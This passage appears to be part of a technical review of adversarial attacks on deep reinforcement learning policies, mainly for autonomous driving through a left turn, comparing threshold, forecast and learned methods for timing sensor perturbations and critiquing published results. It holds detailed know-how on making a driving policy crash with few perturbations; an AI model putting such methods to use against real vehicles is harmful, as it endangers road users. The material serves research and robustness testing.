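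One victim policy chose among five manoeuvres, and the attack's target action was to accelerate at every step. The other policy controlled acceleration and steering directly, and the target was full throttle with a right turn. The average reward per episode fell from 310.58 to 108.22 for the first policy and from 232.78 to 45.44 for the second. Lost speed and time spent outside the right-hand lane also lower the reward, so these figures do not measure collisions alone. The search ran for up to 100 iterations at each time step and sometimes failed to find a working perturbation.

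The paper describes its work as the first use of zeroth-order attacks on deep reinforcement learning. According to Wei and colleagues, Pan and colleagues had already studied a closely related method in 2019, called finite differences, which changes inputs slightly and compares the outputs. With 26 inputs, the basic version approximates the gradient using one query at the current point and one for each input, so 50 iterations of BIM would take 27 × 50 = 1,350 queries. A computer holding a working copy of the policy could run these very quickly. Getting a copy that can be queried is harder, and someone who has extracted one from a car may well have its parameters too.

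Camera images require many more queries because they contain thousands of inputs or more. For driving models that turn sensor data directly into driving commands, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) find that most existing attacks need full access to the model, spend too long on queries, or transfer poorly to other models.

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of queries by fitting a statistical model to the results so far, then trying the input where that model predicts a good result or is still very uncertain. Fan and colleagues describe a black-box attack by He and colleagues that used it to find the perturbation with the largest effect on a car's action. That attack had no target action, so it might produce hard braking as readily as a collision. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* describes DARRL, a 2024 defence also by He and colleagues, which trains against an adversary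 that combines Bayesian optimisation with FGSM and aims for collisions. FGSM requires gradients, which Bayesian optimisation alone does not. Bayesian optimisation also scales poorly as the number of inputs grows, and 26 is already a lot for its standard forms.

### What ε means on the road

The physical size of ε depends on the scaling of the inputs, which neither *Less is More* nor *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* states. If each input runs from 0 to 1 over its full range, the largest errors are these:

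| Input | Assumed range | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to a neighbour | 0–200 m | 2 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.75 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Bearing of a neighbour | 0–360° | 3.6° | 18° | 36° |

An oncoming car at 15 m/s covers ten metres in two-thirds of a second, which can determine whether a gap is wide enough. An error in bearing can matter more than an error in distance. For a car 50 metres away, an 18° error shifts its apparent position by about 16 metres, enough to make it appear to be on a different road.

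If the network instead received raw metres, an ε of 0.05 would be an error of five centimetres rather than ten metres. A policy that crashes because of a five-centimetre error would be unusable with any real sensor, while one that crashes because of a ten-metre error might just be reacting to a seriously wrong picture of the traffic. The published collision rates cannot show how accurate a sensor must be until the scaling is known.

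Zhang, Azad and colleagues scale positions over a range of −100 to 100 and speeds over 0 to 20. They tuned the attack to keep the distortion within 0.2, which they equate with a 10% deviation. This is consistent with inputs running from −1 to 1. If so, a distortion of 0.2 in one input would be roughly 20 metres for position or 2 m/s for speed. However, they describe an attacker who can change a sensor value by 10% of its actual value, which is only 3 metres for a car 30 metres away.

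The bound limits each number separately and places no condition on how the numbers fit together, so it cannot keep perturbations "consistent with the dynamics of real-world environments", as *Sharpening the Spear* says it does. The car reported as front left may have a bearing that puts it directly ahead, two neighbours may overlap, or a car may appear to drive across its lane. The update formula also clips only the perturbation, not the resulting observation, so a stationary car could be reported with a negative speed.

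The errors need not be consistent over time either, because the search starts afresh at each attacked step. Suppose time steps last one second and an oncoming car approaches at a steady 15 m/s. Its true distances at three successive steps are 75, 60 and 45 metres, and the adversary adds ten metres to the second. The policy receives 75, 70 and 45, so the car seems to cover five metres in the first second and 25 in the next, while its reported speed stays within 0.75 m/s of 15 m/s. A continuous attack could keep up a steady false position, but a timed attack switches between true and false data, and each switch can cause a jump. Attacking less often therefore does not necessarily make the interference harder to notice. Replaying old sensor data, as Xiong and Chang do, avoids contradictions within a single observation but can still cause a jump when the replay begins or ends.

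A physically consistent attack would have less control over the action. In the linear example, an adversary that can misreport only one neighbour controls four inputs and can shift the output by 4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 0.76 m/s². To produce the full 4.9 m/s² shift, it would need an ε of 0.325, which is 65 metres on the distance input. A trained policy probably gives more weight to the oncoming car than to one behind, so misreporting only the oncoming car could weaken the attack less than this example suggests.

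The traffic-light study measured such a loss. Its ε of 0.25 corresponds to ten fake vehicles per lane. An attack that used the controller's gradients and could change all 16 inputs in either direction raised the average wait from 5.2 seconds to 56.4. When Saleh and colleagues allowed the attack only to add vehicles to the queues on one approach, the wait was 17.0 seconds, so the restriction removed more than three-quarters of the added delay. It also cut the number of falsified inputs from 16 to two, so the drop reflects the attacker's reduced access as well as the requirement that the false data be physically plausible. The left-turn studies restrict only the size of each error and, in the timed attacks, the number of attacks, so their collision rates correspond to the less restricted case.

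## Choosing the moment by threshold or by forecast

Researchers wrote rules for when to attack before they trained adversaries to choose the moment. The simplest rules compute a score from the victim policy's output at each step and trigger an attack when the score passes a threshold. More complex rules predict what would happen after each possible attack.

### The strategically-timed attack

In Pong, a false image usually does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can cost a point when the ball is about to arrive. Lin and colleagues used the victim policy's own preferences to tell these situations apart. Their idea was that a well-trained policy is nearly indifferent when little depends on its choice, and strongly prefers one action when a mistake would be costly. The strategically-timed attack measures this preference as

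c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s),

the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions. The adversary attacks when c(s) is at least β, a threshold set in advance, and its target action is the least preferred one.

Suppose a driving policy can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. When an oncoming car is close to the junction, the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so c = 0.88. On a clear road the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so c = 0.15. With a threshold of β = 0.5, the adversary waits on the clear road and attacks at the junction, where it tries to make the policy accelerate.

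On average over five Atari games, this rule reduced the victim's reward as much as a continuous attack did, but attacked only 25% of the steps. In a 30-step left turn, 25% would be seven or eight attacks, more than the five that Wei and colleagues allow.

The threshold also controls the number of attacks only indirectly. An adversary with a fixed budget uses it on the first steps that pass β, even when a better opportunity is about to come. In the recursion for the best attack, the threshold in effect changes with the time and the remaining budget.

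Some policies, such as deep Q-networks (DQNs), don't output action probabilities. A DQN estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action and picks the action with the highest value. Lin and colleagues convert these values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^(Q/T). They set the constant T, called the temperature, to 1.

This makes the score depend on the units of the reward. If three actions have values of 10, 9 and 6, their probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the gap between the largest and smallest is 0.71. Dividing every reward by ten changes the values to 1, 0.9 and 0.6. The best behaviour stays the same, but the gap falls to 0.13. An adversary with β = 0.5 would attack in the first case and wait in the second.

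### Other scores

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* tried a different score in the same year, the victim's estimate of its future reward. In Pong, the adversary attacked when this value exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the policy was then close to scoring. It attacked about 120 frames per episode and did far more harm than an adversary that attacked every tenth frame, or about 125 in total. The rule transfers poorly to the left turn, where a safe drive earns reward at every step and an approaching crash lowers the value, so a high value would tend to pick out the safe moments.

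Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, replaced the gap with entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over all m actions:

ζ(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s) / log m.

ζ is 1 when all actions are equally likely and approaches 0 when the policy is certain, so the adversary attacks when ζ is below a threshold. In the driving example, ζ is about 0.34 at the junction and 0.98 on the clear road.

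In the game Breakout, Qu and colleagues cut a DQN policy's score from 224 to 13.7 by changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535. With the same timing settings, the attack on a PPO policy used 27 frames. A given threshold generally selected far fewer frames for DQN, which Qu and colleagues attribute to DQN's use of values instead of probabilities.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ATS-O2A*, combined a revised threshold with two other changes. Their score is

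C = α(π_max − π_min) + (1 − α)(π_max − π_mean),

with α = 0.5. They intended the added term to capture differences among all the actions. However, the mean of m probabilities that sum to 1 is always 1/m, so the term depends only on the largest probability. The new score is therefore much closer to the old one than it looks.

The other changes probably matter more. A separate network, trained on the victim's reward with the sign reversed, chooses the target action, since the action the victim's policy ranks lowest may not be the most harmful. The method then compares the victim's next action with and without the attack, and cancels the attack if they are the same. The printed algorithm executes both actions from the same state, which is possible in a game emulator that can be rewound. In a moving car, the adversary would have to forecast the outcomes.

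Li and colleagues compared attacks on five Atari games using an index that rises with the success rate and the loss of reward, and falls with the number of attacks. Their method scored higher than the strategically-timed attack in all 30 combinations of game, victim algorithm and perturbation method, but it sometimes scored lower than attacks spread evenly over time. Because the method also chose its target actions differently, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better timing.

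### The critical point attack

A forecast can estimate the consequences of a wrong action, which the preference scores leave out. Lin and colleagues had already used one in 2017 for their "enchanting attack", which tries to bring the victim to a chosen state. A video prediction model estimates where a sequence of actions would lead, and a planner searches for the sequence that ends closest to the chosen state. The adversary induces the first action, observes the result and plans again. It does this at every step until the victim reaches that state, rather than choosing when to attack.

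Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used forecasts to decide when to attack. Their critical point attack first needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They trained it on about 20 million frames recorded while the victim was learning. At each step, the adversary then does the following:

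1. It predicts the state M steps ahead if the victim acts undisturbed.
2. It lists every sequence of wrong actions for the next N steps.
3. For each sequence, it predicts the state M steps ahead, with the victim acting normally after the first N steps.
4. It scores the damage as |D(s′) − D(s)|, where s′ and s are the predicted states with and without the attack, and D is a measure of danger written for the task.
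5. If the damage exceeds a threshold Δ, it attacks for N steps. Otherwise it waits one step and starts again.

The description has the adversary choose the most damaging sequence, but the printed algorithm returns the first one that passes Δ.

Sun and colleagues tested this in TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) on a policy that controlled steering. They defined D as the car's distance from the centre of the road. They set N = 1 and M = 3 because a steering error takes a few steps to show its effect. At each step, the adversary compared 200 steering angles. In one example, it predicted that no angle at step 36 would do enough damage, so it waited. At step 64, it predicted that one angle would take the car far off course by step 67, so it attacked.

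A single attack was usually enough to make the car collide or lose control. Sun and colleagues also tested the strategically-timed attack, which needs a finite list of actions, so they trained another policy that chose from seven steering positions. The strategically-timed attack had to act at about 80 of 400 steps to have the same effect.

The score is flawed for driving because it measures the size of a change but not its direction, so moving the car from near the edge of the road to the centre counts as damage. The attack is also designed as if a false observation could produce any steering angle, but a fixed bound ε may prevent this.

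### The antagonist attack

Someone has to write the danger measure D for each new task. Sun and colleagues first considered using the victim's reward instead, which needs no special design, but found that their predictions of it became inaccurate over longer forecasts. Their antagonist attack avoids both D and the prediction model by training a second policy to choose when and how to attack.

At every step, the antagonist policy receives the current state and outputs a number p and a target action. The adversary attacks if p exceeds 0.5 and it has attacks left. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's reward, so over many episodes it learns which choices most reduce the victim's total reward.

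Sun and colleagues tested it on two Atari games and four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used for robots. These are the numbers of attacked steps they found sufficient for a large loss of reward:

| Task | Strategically-timed | Critical point | Antagonist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | – |
| Inverted Pendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
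| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |

A dash means the comparison has no result for that task. In the Atari games, two steps are enough to make the paddle miss a ball, which is easier than making the agent lose a whole match. These low counts are therefore not directly comparable with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues reported for whole episodes. The like-for-like comparison is two steps against five or six, and the improvement is dramatic only in TORCS.

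The antagonist's input does not include the number of attacks it has left. Fan and colleagues kept the antagonist's basic design for their left-turn adversary, but added this input and their collision reward.

### Where the rules fail

In TORCS, Sun and colleagues found that the strategically-timed attack tended to act on a straight (steps 65 to 95), whereas the critical point attack favoured a corner (steps 105 to 135), where the car was less stable. They attribute this to the victim earning more reward on the straight and so strongly preferring some actions over others there, even though a wrong action did little harm.

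The same can happen in a left turn. On an empty road, accelerating is slightly better than braking because the reward favours speed, and training can push the probability of accelerating close to 1 even though the advantage is small. If a time step lasts one second, braking fully from top speed for one step loses about half a point of reward, while a crash halfway through loses about 13, but the preference score can be 0.99 in both situations.

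A policy can also have a weak preference at a dangerous moment. Suppose a car can avoid a collision by braking hard or accelerating clear, but will crash if it holds its speed. If the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, the gap between the most and least likely actions is 0.43. An adversary with β = 0.5 would wait, even though inducing the least likely action would cause a crash.

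Later methods estimate consequences more directly. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an adversary without access to the victim's network. The adversary predicts the next state for each action, estimates the future reward from each state, and attacks when these estimates differ widely. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Tian and colleagues train a network to find the states where replacing the victim's action with a random one most reduces its total reward. They use these states to train an opposing player rather than to falsify observations, but their test for a critical moment would work for either purpose.

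The left-turn policy chooses from a continuous range of accelerations, so it has no least preferred action whose probability could be subtracted, and a TD3 policy has no probabilities at all. Dividing the range into steps, as Sun and colleagues did for steering, means attacking a policy trained for that purpose instead of the original. In *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Qiaoben and colleagues instead trained a strategy to select which frames to attack in continuous control, and it did more harm than attacking every frame. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise uses a mask to concentrate perturbations on selected states in robot control.

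Thresholds also need tuning for each task. Li and colleagues used values from 0.016 in Pong to 0.13 in Breakout. For the critical point attack, Δ worked between 9 and 56 in Pong and between 23 and 43 in Breakout, while the best value in TORCS was about 0.82. These numbers have different units, so a value found for one task doesn't help in choosing one for another. The adversary wastes its attack on a minor disturbance if Δ is too low and may never attack if it is too high.

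An adversary can set the threshold automatically from recent scores. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) does this in an attack that corrupts a wireless controller's rewards during training. The attack keeps a rolling record of how much the victim's two value estimates disagree, and considers attacking only when the latest disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile of that record. This works whatever the score's units, but it only compares each step with recent ones. With a cut-off at the 90th percentile, roughly one step in ten would qualify even on a drive with no dangerous moment.

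Attacks that use forecasts need less of this tuning, but they depend on a prediction model. In TORCS, the critical point attack identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy when predicting three steps ahead. In three games, Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack reached its target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. It did worse in two games with several randomly moving enemies, where the video predictions were less accurate.

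Traffic resembles those two games because other drivers' decisions are uncertain. The model in the critical point attack gives a single prediction and is trained to minimise squared error, so it tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If an oncoming car is equally likely to slow to 5 m/s or continue at 15 m/s, the prediction that minimises expected squared error is 10 m/s, which matches neither outcome. Such errors accumulate over a longer forecast, but a short forecast misses attacks whose effects build over several steps.

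The danger measure would also have to change. Distance from the centre of the road is a poor measure of the danger in a left turn where the car stays on its path but enters the junction at the wrong time. A suitable measure would have to include the positions and speeds of other vehicles.

### What rules still offer

The strategically-timed attack needs no training of its own. It decides whether to attack after one evaluation of the victim's network, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024). The survey lists the critical point attack as needing a trained model and then one evaluation, but this understates the computation its search requires. With 200 steering angles and a three-step forecast, the adversary makes about 600 predictions at every time step. Planning two consecutive attacks would mean comparing 40,000 sequences.

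Forecasting may still be practical for a company testing its own driving policy. If the company can save and restore the simulator's state, it can use the simulator in place of the learned prediction model and repeat each case with different traffic. This would remove the model's errors, though the results would still depend on how realistic the simulator is.

Rules are also easier to inspect than learned triggers. A tester can plot c(s) over an episode and see why the adversary attacked at one step and waited at another. The critical point attack gives more detail: the wrong action, the predicted position of the car and the damage score that triggered the attack. A learned trigger outputs only its decision, so the tester has to work out the reason from many episodes.

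Fan and colleagues reject thresholds and forecasts for driving because both require careful design and manual tuning. However, *Less is More* compares its learned adversary with random, continuous and action-overwriting attacks, but not with the strategically-timed or critical point attack. The argument against using thresholds or forecasts in the left turn therefore relies on their known limitations and on results from other tasks. A critical point attack with a danger measure designed for junctions might perform almost as well as the learned adversary, but it would need more computation at each step.

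## Training an adversary to choose the moment

An adversary can also learn when to attack through trial and error against the same victim policy over many simulated episodes. In *Less is More*, Fan and colleagues trained one for the left turn, starting from the antagonist attack by Sun and colleagues. They changed that attack's inputs and reward, and ended each training episode as soon as the attack budget ran out.

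### The algorithm step by step

During training, each time step runs as follows:

1. The simulator supplies the observation oₜ, and the victim policy computes the action aₜ that it would take on this correct data.
2. The adversary receives oₜ, aₜ and nₜ, the number of attacks left. In the left turn, this makes 28 numbers.
3. It outputs a trigger value pₜ between −1 and 1, and a target action a′ₜ.
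4. If pₜ is above zero and at least one attack is left, a separate routine computes a perturbation aimed at a′ₜ, and the count falls by one. Only this routine needs gradients. Otherwise the observation stays as it was.
5. The victim policy acts on the observation it receives, and the simulator advances one step. The adversary's reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
6. The algorithm stores the step. If no attacks are left, it ends the episode and starts a new one.

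After each batch of steps, PPO updates the adversary's network. The victim policy never changes.

The victim policy's intended action aₜ helps the adversary judge what an attack can achieve. If the victim is about to brake hard, for example, a full perturbation may only make the car coast, so the adversary can learn to wait. Because the adversary also sees its remaining budget nₜ, it can be more selective with its last attack than with its first.

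PPO draws both outputs from a normal distribution, so the trigger value is a continuous number, and the cut-off at zero turns it into a yes-or-no decision. A single network can then learn both when to attack and which action to target. With FGSM, the adversary in effect chooses at each step whether to wait, push the acceleration up or push it down.

### How PPO gives credit for a crash

PPO trains two networks. The actor is the adversary's policy. The critic estimates the reward still to come, which is roughly the probability of a crash. From these estimates PPO computes an advantage Âₜ for every step, a measure of how much better things went after that step than the critic expected. It then updates the actor to increase

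E[ min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − c, 1 + c) Âₜ ) ],

where ρₜ is the probability of the chosen output under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely. The clip function removes any benefit from pushing ρₜ further than c from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, so a few lucky crashes in one batch cannot transform the policy.

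Part of the credit for a crash goes to earlier steps. Fan and colleagues kept the default settings of their software library, Stable Baselines3, which multiply this credit by about 0.94 for each step back. If the reward for a crash at step 17 is 0.7 higher than the critic predicted, step 14 receives about 0.58 and step 7 about 0.38. Steps at which the adversary waited also receive credit, so it can learn to save its attacks even though the reward does not penalise early ones.

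### Ending the episode when the budget runs out

Once the adversary has used its last attack, its outputs no longer affect the car. If this happens at step 10 of 30, the remaining 20 steps contain no information about when to attack. The adversary would also receive a reward for any later crash, even one unrelated to its attacks. Ending the episode at that point, which Fan and colleagues call trajectory clipping, removes these steps from the training data.

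The method also discards some useful information, because the printed algorithm ends the episode immediately after the step with the last attack, so a crash one step later earns no reward. An adversary trained this way has an incentive to save its last attack unless a crash will follow at once. Xiong and Chang adopted the same method but let the episode continue for a limited number of steps after the last attack and counted a crash during those steps as a success.

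Fan and colleagues list ablation studies, which remove one component at a time, among their contributions, but report none. There are good reasons to expect the extra inputs and the clipping to help, but *Less is More* does not measure their effect.

### Results for four victim policies

Fan and colleagues attacked policies trained with PPO, SAC, TD3 and FNI-RL (fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning). To steer the policy towards safer driving, FNI-RL, a method by He and colleagues, adds a model of how dangerous the current situation is. Each result comes from 100 test episodes.

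Three other attacks served as baselines for the timed attack. The continuous attack learns its target actions in the same way but has to attack at every step. The random attack also acts at every step but picks its target actions at random. The last attack overwrites the victim policy's action directly, and its adversary learns both when to do so and which action to impose.

The table gives collision rates, with the average number of attacks per episode in brackets. All the perturbations come from FGSM.

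| Victim | No attack | Timed | Continuous | Random | Action overwritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 10% | 96% (2.5) | 98% (17.4) | 46% (25.8) | 100% (1.6) |
| SAC | 0% | 88% (2.7) | 94% (20.1) | 47% (24.6) | 100% (3.9) |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% (2.0) | 100% (17.4) | 76% (22.2) | 94% (1.9) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% (2.8) | 100% (16.7) | 49% (23.9) | 94% (2.8) |

With PGD, the timed attack caused collisions in 89% to 98% of episodes, using 2.1 to 3.4 attacks on average. The safety-oriented FNI-RL policy did no better than the others.

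A few well-chosen attacks therefore caused nearly as many collisions as an attack at every step. For PPO, 100 episodes are too few to distinguish the two collision rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98% for the timed attack and from 93% to 99% for the continuous one. These intervals cover only the randomness of the test episodes. If Fan and colleagues had trained the adversary again from a different random start, the result could have varied more than these intervals suggest.

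The adversary may have learned mostly to make the car accelerate into the junction. The PPO policy averaged 13.1 m/s without an attack and 13.5 m/s under the timed attack, even though the adversary acted at only two or three steps. The average speed of 16.61 m/s listed for TD3 must be a mistake, because it is above the 15 m/s limit.

### What the comparisons can and cannot separate

Random attacks caused collisions in 38% to 76% of episodes across the four victim policies and both perturbation methods. Policies that crash this often under random attacks are fragile, and even mediocre timing might produce a high collision rate against them. All four had trained for only 12,000 steps, and the TD3 policy crashed in a fifth of episodes without any attack. But poor driving cannot fully explain the results, since the SAC policy never collided without an attack and collided in 88% to 98% of episodes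 under the timed attack.

The random and timed attacks differ in how often they occur, when they occur and which actions they target, so comparing them cannot show how much the timing contributed. *Less is More* does not include two controls that would be better for this. One would use two or three attacks at random moments, with learned target actions. The other would always push the acceleration up, with only the moment of attack learned.

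The comparison with the continuous attack has a different weakness. That attack acts at every step, so its attack count is the length of the episode. PPO's count of 17.4 mainly reflects the fact that the car usually crashed at around step 17. The rewards and speeds imply that episodes under the timed attack lasted about 18 steps, so both attacks caused crashes at roughly the same stage of the turn. A continuous attack that began only at step 14 might need about four attacks, with no learned trigger, and would be a much harder baseline to beat.

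Some of the trained adversaries also fell well short of the best possible attack. Against the SAC policy with PGD, the continuous attack caused collisions in 79% of episodes and the timed attack in 98%. An adversary that attacks at every step can still leave the car's action almost unchanged by choosing the car's intended action as the PGD target, so the best continuous attack should do about as well as the best timed one. The 19-point gap is too large to explain by chance over 100 test episodes, so the continuous adversary had probably not learned enough.

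The same reasoning applies to overwriting the action, which Fan and colleagues treat as an ideal case. An adversary that can overwrite the action can impose any action that a false observation could produce. In heavier traffic, however, overwriting caused collisions in 88% of SAC episodes, while false observations computed with PGD caused them in 96%. The overwriting adversary had therefore probably not found the best attack either.

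### The efficiency score

To combine damage and restraint in one number, Fan and colleagues define attack efficiency as

AE = collision rate × exp(−k × average number of attacks),

with k = 0.05. At this setting, an attack that always causes a collision but needs 16 attempts scores 0.45, the same as one that succeeds half the time with two attempts. Crashes that would have happened anyway also count towards the score.

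For PPO with FGSM, the timed attack scores

0.96 × exp(−0.05 × 2.51) = 0.85,

and the continuous attack scores

0.98 × exp(−0.05 × 17.42) = 0.41.

The timed attack's score is about 106% higher, but this figure depends almost entirely on k:

| k | Advantage of the timed attack |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | −2% |
| 0.01 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 106% |
| 0.1 | 335% |

Fan and colleagues say that k adjusts the weights of the two quantities, but they give no reason for choosing 0.05. The right value would depend on how much each extra attack disadvantages the adversary, for example by raising the risk of detection, and they did not measure that. The collision rate and the attack count are more informative separately.

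The paper also overstates its average gains. It reports an average improvement of 160% over the continuous attack, but the eight comparisons in its main table average about 120%. The gains range from 85% to 227%, and the largest comes from the SAC case in which the continuous adversary seems to have learned poorly. The other seven average 104%. The paper also states that efficiency improves by at least 130% in all cases, but only that SAC case reaches this level. The abstract gives a figure of more than 130% as well. The average improvement over the random attack is about 490%, compared with the stated 654%.

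The figures for other traffic densities have similar problems. Some of the printed PPO scores do not follow from the formula. For example, the continuous attack with FGSM in heavy traffic should score 0.25, but the table gives 0.41. Recalculating every score from the collision rates and attack counts gives average gains of about 116% in light traffic and 111% in heavy traffic, compared with the stated 141% and 131%. All these numbers are from the December 2024 preprint, and the figures in the 2025 *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* version may differ.

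### The effect of the budget

Fan and colleagues varied the attack budget when using FGSM against the FNI-RL policy. The collision rate was 86% with budgets of five to seven, 88% with eight, and 94% with nine and ten. The average number of attacks stayed between 2.6 and 3.6 and did not rise steadily with the budget. Fan and colleagues attribute the higher collision rates to wider exploration during training, since an adversary with a larger budget can try more combinations. The evidence is weak, because a difference of eight points is close to what chance alone could produce in 100 episodes.

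The adversary can use far fewer attacks than its budget allows because a collision ends the episode. The rule for ending training episodes may also make it less likely to use its last attack.

The abstract reports a collision rate above 90% "within three attacks" in most cases. Three is about the average number per episode, not a limit, and many episodes had more. In light traffic, the adversary using FGSM against FNI-RL averaged 3.62 attacks with a standard deviation of 3.39, so some episodes must have had at least seven. Fan and colleagues separately tested trained adversaries under a strict limit. With three or four attacks allowed, the collision rate was above 70% in most cases, which is the better figure for what an adversary can do with so few attacks.

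Extra attacks help partly because some perturbations fail to produce the target action. An adversary with attacks left can then try again at the next step.

### The effect of traffic

Fan and colleagues repeated the test with arrival probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 per second instead of the usual 0.5. Each cell below shows the collision rate without an attack, then the rate under the timed attack with FGSM.

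| Victim | Light traffic (0.3) | Standard (0.5) | Heavy traffic (0.7) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 32% → 78% | 10% → 96% | 6% → 92% |
| SAC | 12% → 74% | 0% → 88% | 6% → 88% |
| TD3 | 20% → 82% | 20% → 94% | 16% → 92% |
| FNI-RL | 2% → 64% | 2% → 94% | 0% → 96% |

The attack works less well in light traffic, probably because a car is less often in the way when the adversary makes the victim accelerate. Overwriting the victim's action also became less effective, with collision rates of 70% to 84%, so weak perturbations cannot be the main reason for the drop. The attack's effectiveness differs little between standard and heavy traffic.

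Oddly, the PPO policy crashed most often in light traffic when nobody attacked it. Its collision rate there was 32% without an attack and 28% under the random FGSM attack, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

### Why a small budget makes learning hard

An adversary can learn the right moment to attack only after it has attacked then, which a small budget makes unlikely at first. An untrained PPO adversary attacks at about half of all steps because its trigger value is equally likely to be above or below zero. It therefore uses up a budget of five attacks after ten steps on average, but collisions in the left turn tend to happen around step 17.

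Suppose that only attacks from step 15 onwards can cause a crash. The untrained adversary has an attack left by then only if it has attacked at most four times in the first 14 steps. The probability of this is

(1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.09,

where the terms count the ways to place zero to four attacks. With a budget of four the probability falls to 0.03, and with a budget of ten it rises to 0.91. This supports Fan and colleagues' explanation that larger budgets help exploration.

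Ending episodes early makes up for some of the loss. In 400 full episodes, which take 12,000 steps, an untrained adversary would reach step 15 with an attack left about 36 times. If each episode stops when the attack budget runs out, the average length drops to ten steps, so the same 12,000 steps allow 1,200 episodes, and about 108 of them reach step 15 with an attack left.

A simpler remedy might be to start with an adversary that seldom attacks. If it attacked at 10% of steps, it would still have an attack left at step 15 in 99% of episodes. It would attack at least once between steps 15 and 18 in about 34% of episodes, compared with 8% for the adversary that attacks half the time.

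The collision reward adds to the difficulty because a near miss earns nothing. Even after a crash, the adversary has to learn which of several attacks contributed to it.

The adversaries in *Less is More* trained for only 12,000 steps. By default, Stable Baselines3 collects 2,048 steps before each round of PPO updates, so 12,000 steps allow about six rounds. Sun and colleagues trained their antagonists for 8 million frames on the MuJoCo robot tasks. High collision rates after so little training suggest that this version of the left turn was easy to attack, with one dangerous stretch, fragile victim policies and a simple harmful action.

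In the group's next study, *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan and colleagues trained the same kind of adversary for 512,000 steps, with a budget of four and ε = 0.05. They repeated the training from five random starts. The victims were also better drivers, crashing in no more than 2% of episodes without an attack. In the left turn, the average collision rate under attack was 55% for PPO, 72% for SAC and 39% for TD3. The TD3 result varied by ±23 percentage points between training runs, so some adversaries learned a useful attack and others largely failed.

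These rates are far below the 88% to 98% in *Less is More*, despite more than 40 times as much training. The cause is uncertain because the studies use different victims and perturbation methods, and the training details in *Less is More* specify neither ε nor the budget for the main comparison. The later figures better indicate how reliably such an adversary learns because they are averages over several training runs.

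### Separate updates for the trigger and the target action

Even when the adversary waits, it outputs a target action, which goes unused. Ordinary PPO treats the target and the decision to wait or attack as one action and updates them together. If the adversary waits at step 8 with a target of full braking, and a later attack causes a crash, PPO makes that target more likely in similar situations. In a 17-step episode with three attacks, 14 of the 17 updates to the target action are noise of this kind.

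In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decoupled Adversarial Policy*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2022) split the adversary into a switch policy, which decides whether to attack, and a lure policy, which chooses the target action, and updated the two separately. *Less is More* uses the same names for its two outputs but trains both outputs with a single PPO objective.

Xiong and Chang write a similar idea as one formula. Their adversary chooses which sensor to delay instead of a target action, and minimises

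L = L_trigger + 1(attack) × L_sensor,

where 1(attack) equals 1 if the adversary attacked at that step and 0 if it waited. The trigger learns from every step, but the choice of sensor is updated only when it had an effect. They trained this adversary for 800,000 steps in CARLA, where its collision rates against PPO and SAC policies were much lower than those in SUMO.

Mo and colleagues also prepared their perturbations in advance. According to Fan and colleagues, Mo's group used a database of universal perturbations, each of which reliably produces one action across many observations, so the adversary avoids attacks that fail to take effect. The method suits a victim with few possible actions, but Fan and colleagues consider it hard to extend to driving, where acceleration is continuous and traffic varies.

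Another way to learn from rare crashes is to store them and train on each one many times. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan and colleagues do this by training their adversary with SAC instead of PPO.

### Guidance from earlier successful attacks

*Sharpening the Spear* gives the adversary a head start by having it imitate past successful attacks. Fan and colleagues recorded how several adversaries trained with the earlier method behaved in different scenarios, and kept only the episodes that ended in a successful attack. Because waiting is far more common than attacking, they removed some waiting steps at random. This produced 250,000 examples, each pairing an adversary's input with its decision.

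They then trained an "expert" to predict the decision from the input, a technique called behaviour cloning. The expert consists of five models, each containing three smaller networks and a router that sets each network's weight. It outputs a normal distribution over the trigger value and target action, and the variance grows when the five models' predictions diverge.

The new adversary learns with PPO, but its objective includes a penalty for departing from the expert:

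PPO objective − β × D_KL(adversary ‖ expert).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. If the adversary's trigger value has a mean of −0.2, the expert's has a mean of 0.8, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is 2.0. If the expert is less certain, with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence falls to about 0.8. The adversary can therefore explore more freely where the expert's models disagree.

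The expert is a useful guide early in training, but imitating it too closely would preserve its mistakes. Fan and colleagues therefore reduce β as the adversary improves:

β = η × (R* − R̄)ᵏ.

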